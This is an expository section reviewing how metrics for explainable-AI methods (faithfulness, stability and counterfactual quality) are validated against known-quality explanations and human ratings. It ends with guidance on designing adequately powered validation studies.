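*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares faithfulness metrics for feature attributions on images and text. Liedeker and colleagues cite it as evidence that these metrics often correlate only weakly and can rank methods inconsistently. A method's rank therefore depends partly on which metric is used, though weak correlations don't show that any of the metrics is wrong.

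In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) turned such checks into a numerical test called MetaQuantus. It checks whether a metric's scores stay about the same after a minor change and respond to a disruptive one. A metric that gave every explanation 0.7 would pass the first check perfectly and fail the second. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies MetaQuantus to metrics for satellite images, describes two forms of each check. One uses the scores for a single explanation method, and the other uses the ranking of several methods. The highest overall score is 1, for a metric that does well on every check. The procedure takes a lot of computation when the methods or metrics are slow.

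Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics. Pixel Flipping, which removes single pixels in order of importance, did best, though not perfectly. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) objected that this test and the earlier one depend on different assumptions about how a good metric behaves. They preferred to test metrics on explanations whose quality they already knew.

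### Metrics tested on explanations of known quality

They used a decision tree, a model that sends each input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches an output. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Their explanation of an output lists the pixels that the tree tested on the way to it, and weights each pixel by how well that test had sorted the training examples. Because this explanation comes from the tree itself, they regard it as perfectly faithful and expect a sound metric to give it a perfect score. These are the averages over 2,000 new images of each kind:

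| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate both correlate the attributions with the changes in output caused by removing regions of the input. Faithfulness Estimate removes one region at a time, while Faithfulness Correlation removes several together. Region Perturbation removes regions from most to least important and averages the drop in output.

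Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. But a faithful explanation can get less than a perfect score on them. In the four-feature example, the exact Shapley values (3,1,1,0) correlate at 0.89 with the drops from single removals (3,2,2,0), so their Faithfulness Estimate would be below 1. Even the best removal order for that model gives an average drop of 4.5 from an output of 5, or 0.90 when the full output is rescaled to 1.

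The tree's explanation may also fail a removal test without either being wrong. Suppose a tree first tests x1 and outputs 1 if x1 is 1. Otherwise it tests x2 and outputs its value. At (1,1) the tree never tests x2, so the explanation gives x1 all the importance. But setting x1 to 0 doesn't change the output, because the tree then tests x2 and still outputs 1. The explanation accurately describes the path the tree took, while the test correctly measures the effect of removing x1.

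The difference between the two backgrounds is better evidence against the metrics. The same procedure produced both sets of explanations, yet Faithfulness Correlation fell by more than half. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to out-of-distribution inputs, because blacked-out pixels blend into a black background but not into a textured one. Repeating the test with a different replacement value would help confirm this explanation.

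In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) also tested two metrics of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. MAX-Sensitivity and AVG-Sensitivity measure the largest and the average change in the explanation over nearby inputs, so a perfectly stable explanation scores 0. Explanations from a decision tree scored 0.000 on both metrics, as expected. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random noise, which they expected to score 1. It scored 0.011 and 0.010, which would indicate almost perfect stability.

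The expected score of 1 is doubtful, because neither metric has an upper limit. By the printed formula, two independent sets of standard Gaussian noise on a 128 × 128 image would differ by about √(2 × 128²) = 181, not 0.01. The published values may be so small because the program divided this difference by the magnitude of the image. For an image with pixel values around 128, on a scale up to 255, that would give 181/(128 × 128) = 0.011. The metrics would then have responded to the randomness, but on a scale where 0.011 is large. Scoring ordinary explanations of the same images would have shown whether 0.011 is large for these metrics.

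*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports the same two tests on additional stability metrics. Only the Local Lipschitz Estimate passed both. It divides the change in the explanation by the small change in the input, so random explanations get a large score. The framework, designed for health applications, adopts this metric for stability and leaves out faithfulness metrics because nobody has verified them.

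Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti report that studies of this kind consistently find many widely used metrics unreliable. The instability across datasets and settings supports that conclusion, but the failures to reach a perfect score are much weaker evidence for it unless the researcher has shown that the explanation should reach one.

### Seven metrics against 167 raters

Testing whether a metric predicts human judgements requires collecting those judgements. Liedeker and colleagues did this in 2026 for counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, one might show that a mushroom classified as poisonous would have been classified as edible if it had a different odour.

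The researchers used one method to explain models trained on three tables of data, which covered mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They grouped the explanations by their scores on seven metrics and sampled from every group, taking 30 explanations each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
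| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new class, multiplied by a second model's |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the new class |
| Completeness | The changed features' share of the SHAP importance of the top five |

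Each of the 167 participants rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were closely related, and the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings, and the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.10 to 0.49.

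Correlations can be weak over the whole sample because stronger ones in individual datasets cancel out. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52, so the sign for diversity differed between the two datasets. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

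Some of this variation is chance, because a correlation based on about 28 explanations per dataset has a standard error of around 0.2. But the average standard deviation across datasets was 0.31, which is more than sampling error would usually produce. The change of sign for diversity is also too large to explain easily by chance.

The direction of the raters' preferences is less certain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", but Liedeker and colleagues interpret higher ratings as better and conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms. The published averages, such as 1.87 for understandability, make more sense on the original scale. If the correlations also use that scale, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms, and explanations with higher trust scores got worse ratings. The sizes of the correlations and the disagreement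 between datasets are the same either way.

Combining the metrics did not reliably help predict the ratings. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model and tested each on explanations left out of training. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.474, and linear regression averaged −1.253.

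For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, which the paper presents as a representative case, random forests did better, averaging 0.067 and reaching 0.33 at best with three metrics. But the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations is probably partly luck. The poor averages are also limited evidence, because a model trained on 20 to 24 explanations can easily fit noise. A good combination of metrics may exist even though nobody could learn it from this little data.

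The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.5 in the two larger datasets and about 0.54 in the heart disease dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is enough, because a useful substitute for human ratings should correlate strongly with them. That is reasonable for someone who wants to replace a human study, but a researcher who only wants to discard the worst explanations before running one might settle for a correlation of 0.3, which the study could easily have missed within a single dataset.

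The study also measured lay people's opinions of the explanations, not what they could do with them. It didn't test whether faithfulness scores predict those opinions. The researchers had already checked that each of the 85 counterfactuals changed the model's output, so they were all accurate in that respect. Most of the metrics describe other properties, such as how much the input changes. These metrics are common largely because researchers believe people prefer explanations with those properties, so ratings are a fair test of them.

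### From ratings to performance

Earlier studies of explanations in words found similarly weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of them. The best of ten scores reached 0.29 in a study by Kayser and colleagues, and the best of eleven reached 0.39 in one by Clinciu and colleagues. In the Clinciu study, two kinds of human rating correlated with each other at 0.82, so people's judgements were consistent enough for a better score to predict.

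Schuff and colleagues studied question-answering systems that select sentences from Wikipedia to support their answers. They took ten systems from a public leaderboard and made five artificial ones, some with random answers or random sentences. Each of 75 crowd workers judged 25 answers from one system. The leaderboard's main score, joint-F1, compares a system's answer and supporting sentences with those that annotators chose. It correlated moderately with people's ratings of how well the explanations helped them understand where the answer came from, but most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

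The artificial system that gave the annotators' own answers and sentences had a perfect joint-F1, but seven of the real systems got higher usability ratings. Only five people rated each system, so the exact order is unreliable. Still, if the reference reflects what users want, an explanation that matches it exactly should not rank in the middle.

Among systems submitted within the same twelve months, the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive to weak or negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. That is plausible, but with only ten real systems spread over about three years, each period contains very few.

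Good ratings would not show that people benefit from an explanation, either. Schuff and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants preferred and trusted one decision aid but performed significantly better with another.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen measured how well people performed when they used heat maps while working with an image classifier. The heat maps helped people no more than similar training images did. On the difficult task of identifying dog breeds, people and the classifier together did worse with heat maps than the classifier did alone. The usual automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well people and the classifier did together.

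*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output on new images in three situations: finding a bias, learning a visual strategy that untrained people don't know, and understanding the classifier's mistakes. The same method could help much more in one situation than in another, so a single faithfulness score per method could not have predicted all of these results. The partial match between SimEvals and its user studies is more encouraging, and probably arose because the simulated reader did the same task as the people.

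### A score that matched expert judgement

Not every comparison has been negative. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compares seven metrics on explanations of networks that analyse brain scans. The explanations came from eight attribution methods, and the scans from two large collections, UK Biobank and ADNI. It checks the metrics against two statistical measures of brain anatomy and assessments by expert radiologists.

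Many common metrics had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence, and the type of network often affected the scores more than the quality of the explanation did. The only metric that did well throughout measures how similar the explanations remain when the researcher retrains the network from different random starting weights.

This result is useful for anyone choosing heat maps to show to radiologists, but the metric doesn't measure faithfulness. If two training runs produce models that rely on different features, a faithful method will explain them differently and score lower on stability. A method that always highlighted the same anatomy, whatever the network had learned, would be perfectly stable. In practice the metric may work because networks tend to agree on strong signals of disease and differ in the accidental patterns they pick up, so an auditor who wants to find those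 patterns needs a different score.

Going by the published summary, the radiologists also judged the explanations without using them to make diagnoses. Whether the maps they preferred lead to better decisions still needs to be tested.

### Must a faithfulness score predict satisfaction?

A common reply to these studies is that faithfulness scores were never meant to predict what people like. Schlegel and colleagues say more generally that automatic metrics are not meant to establish whether an explanation is useful. Schuff and colleagues also separate the two questions by assuming that explanations are faithful and discussing only the qualities that a user can judge without access to the model.

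A score doesn't need to predict what human studies find when the claim is only about the model. If an engineer wants to know whether a classifier relies on the word "Posting", it doesn't matter whether readers like the explanation. A strong correlation between the score and reader satisfaction could even be a warning sign, because people tend to prefer explanations that match their own reasoning, and a flawed model reasons differently.

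Only evidence about people can support a paper's claim that a method with a better score will serve users better. Some metrics compare an explanation with human annotations, or reward small changes because people supposedly prefer them. These metrics depend on an assumption about human judgement, so a poor correlation with human ratings counts directly against them.

Task performance is a harder case because accurate information about a model should, other things being equal, help participants who have to predict what it will do. If a faithfulness score is unrelated to their success, the score may be wrong, or the explanations may be accurate but hard to use. Testing the same explanations on a simulated reader can help distinguish these possibilities.

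### Validating a proxy with a small human study

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking automatic scores against human studies before relying on them. A small study can check one metric for one kind of user.

The outcome measured in a human study should match the claim the metric will support. If the claim is that explanations help people find errors, the outcome should be the number of errors they find. Schuff and colleagues advise recording both behaviour, such as accuracy and time, and opinions, such as trust and mental effort. They also recommend asking participants for comments, which can reveal problems that the questions missed.

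**A study should sample explanations across the whole range of scores.** A researcher who tests only the best explanations will underestimate how strongly the metric correlates with human results. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the sample has half the usual spread of scores, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28. Sampling from groups with different scores, as Liedeker and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The study should also include random explanations as a negative control, but the researcher should analyse them separately, because a metric may distinguish real explanations from random ones without being able to rank the real ones.

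**Calculate how many explanations are needed.** For a correlation r, a standard approximation is

n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The value 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists.

- For r = 0.5, z = ½ · ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549, so n = (2.802/0.549)² + 3 ≈ 29.
- For r = 0.3, z = ½ · ln(1.3/0.7) = 0.310, so n = (2.802/0.310)² + 3 ≈ 85.
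- For r = 0.1, z = 0.100 and n is about 783.

Here n counts explanations, not participants. Asking another hundred people about the same 29 explanations leaves n at 29, though it does make the average rating of each one more accurate. That matters because noise in the ratings weakens the correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, and two people's ratings of the same set of explanations correlate at only 0.1. The table shows the effect of averaging over more people:

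| Ratings per explanation | Expected correlation | Explanations needed | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 312 | 312 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 86 | 430 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 41 | 984 |

When explanations are easy to generate, collecting a few ratings for each of many explanations is therefore more efficient than collecting many ratings for each of a few. These totals assume that the errors in different ratings are independent. Errors in ratings from the same person usually aren't, so a real study needs somewhat more ratings and an analysis that allows for differences between raters.

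If a researcher wants to use the metric to choose between explanation methods, the sample size n is the number of methods. With ten methods, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was at least 0.79. Even if a metric picks out the better explanations from a single method, it may not be able to rank different methods.

Researchers should report the correlation between metric scores and human results separately for each dataset, with a confidence interval. A single figure can hide a correlation that is positive on one dataset and negative on another. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for such information. It covers the property a metric measures, the models and data behind the evidence, and whether the validation involved people. Where related metrics disagree, the form requires researchers to state which property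 takes priority for the intended use and why.

Schuff and colleagues also advise against averaging several scores into one, and propose ranking systems in tiers instead. A system is in the top tier if any system that beats it on one score does worse on another. This avoids having to weigh usability against speed, but it may not narrow the choice much. When they applied it to their human ratings, eight of the 15 systems reached the top tier, including one that gave random answers alongside the annotators' supporting sentences.

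A validation can also go out of date. Schuff and colleagues accept that a new task needs a grace period, because there are too few systems at first to test a metric on, and they recommend repeating the test periodically afterward. Retesting matters most once developers train explanation methods on the metric itself, as with the networks trained on deletion and insertion scores. The explanations in the original study then no longer resemble the ones being scored.
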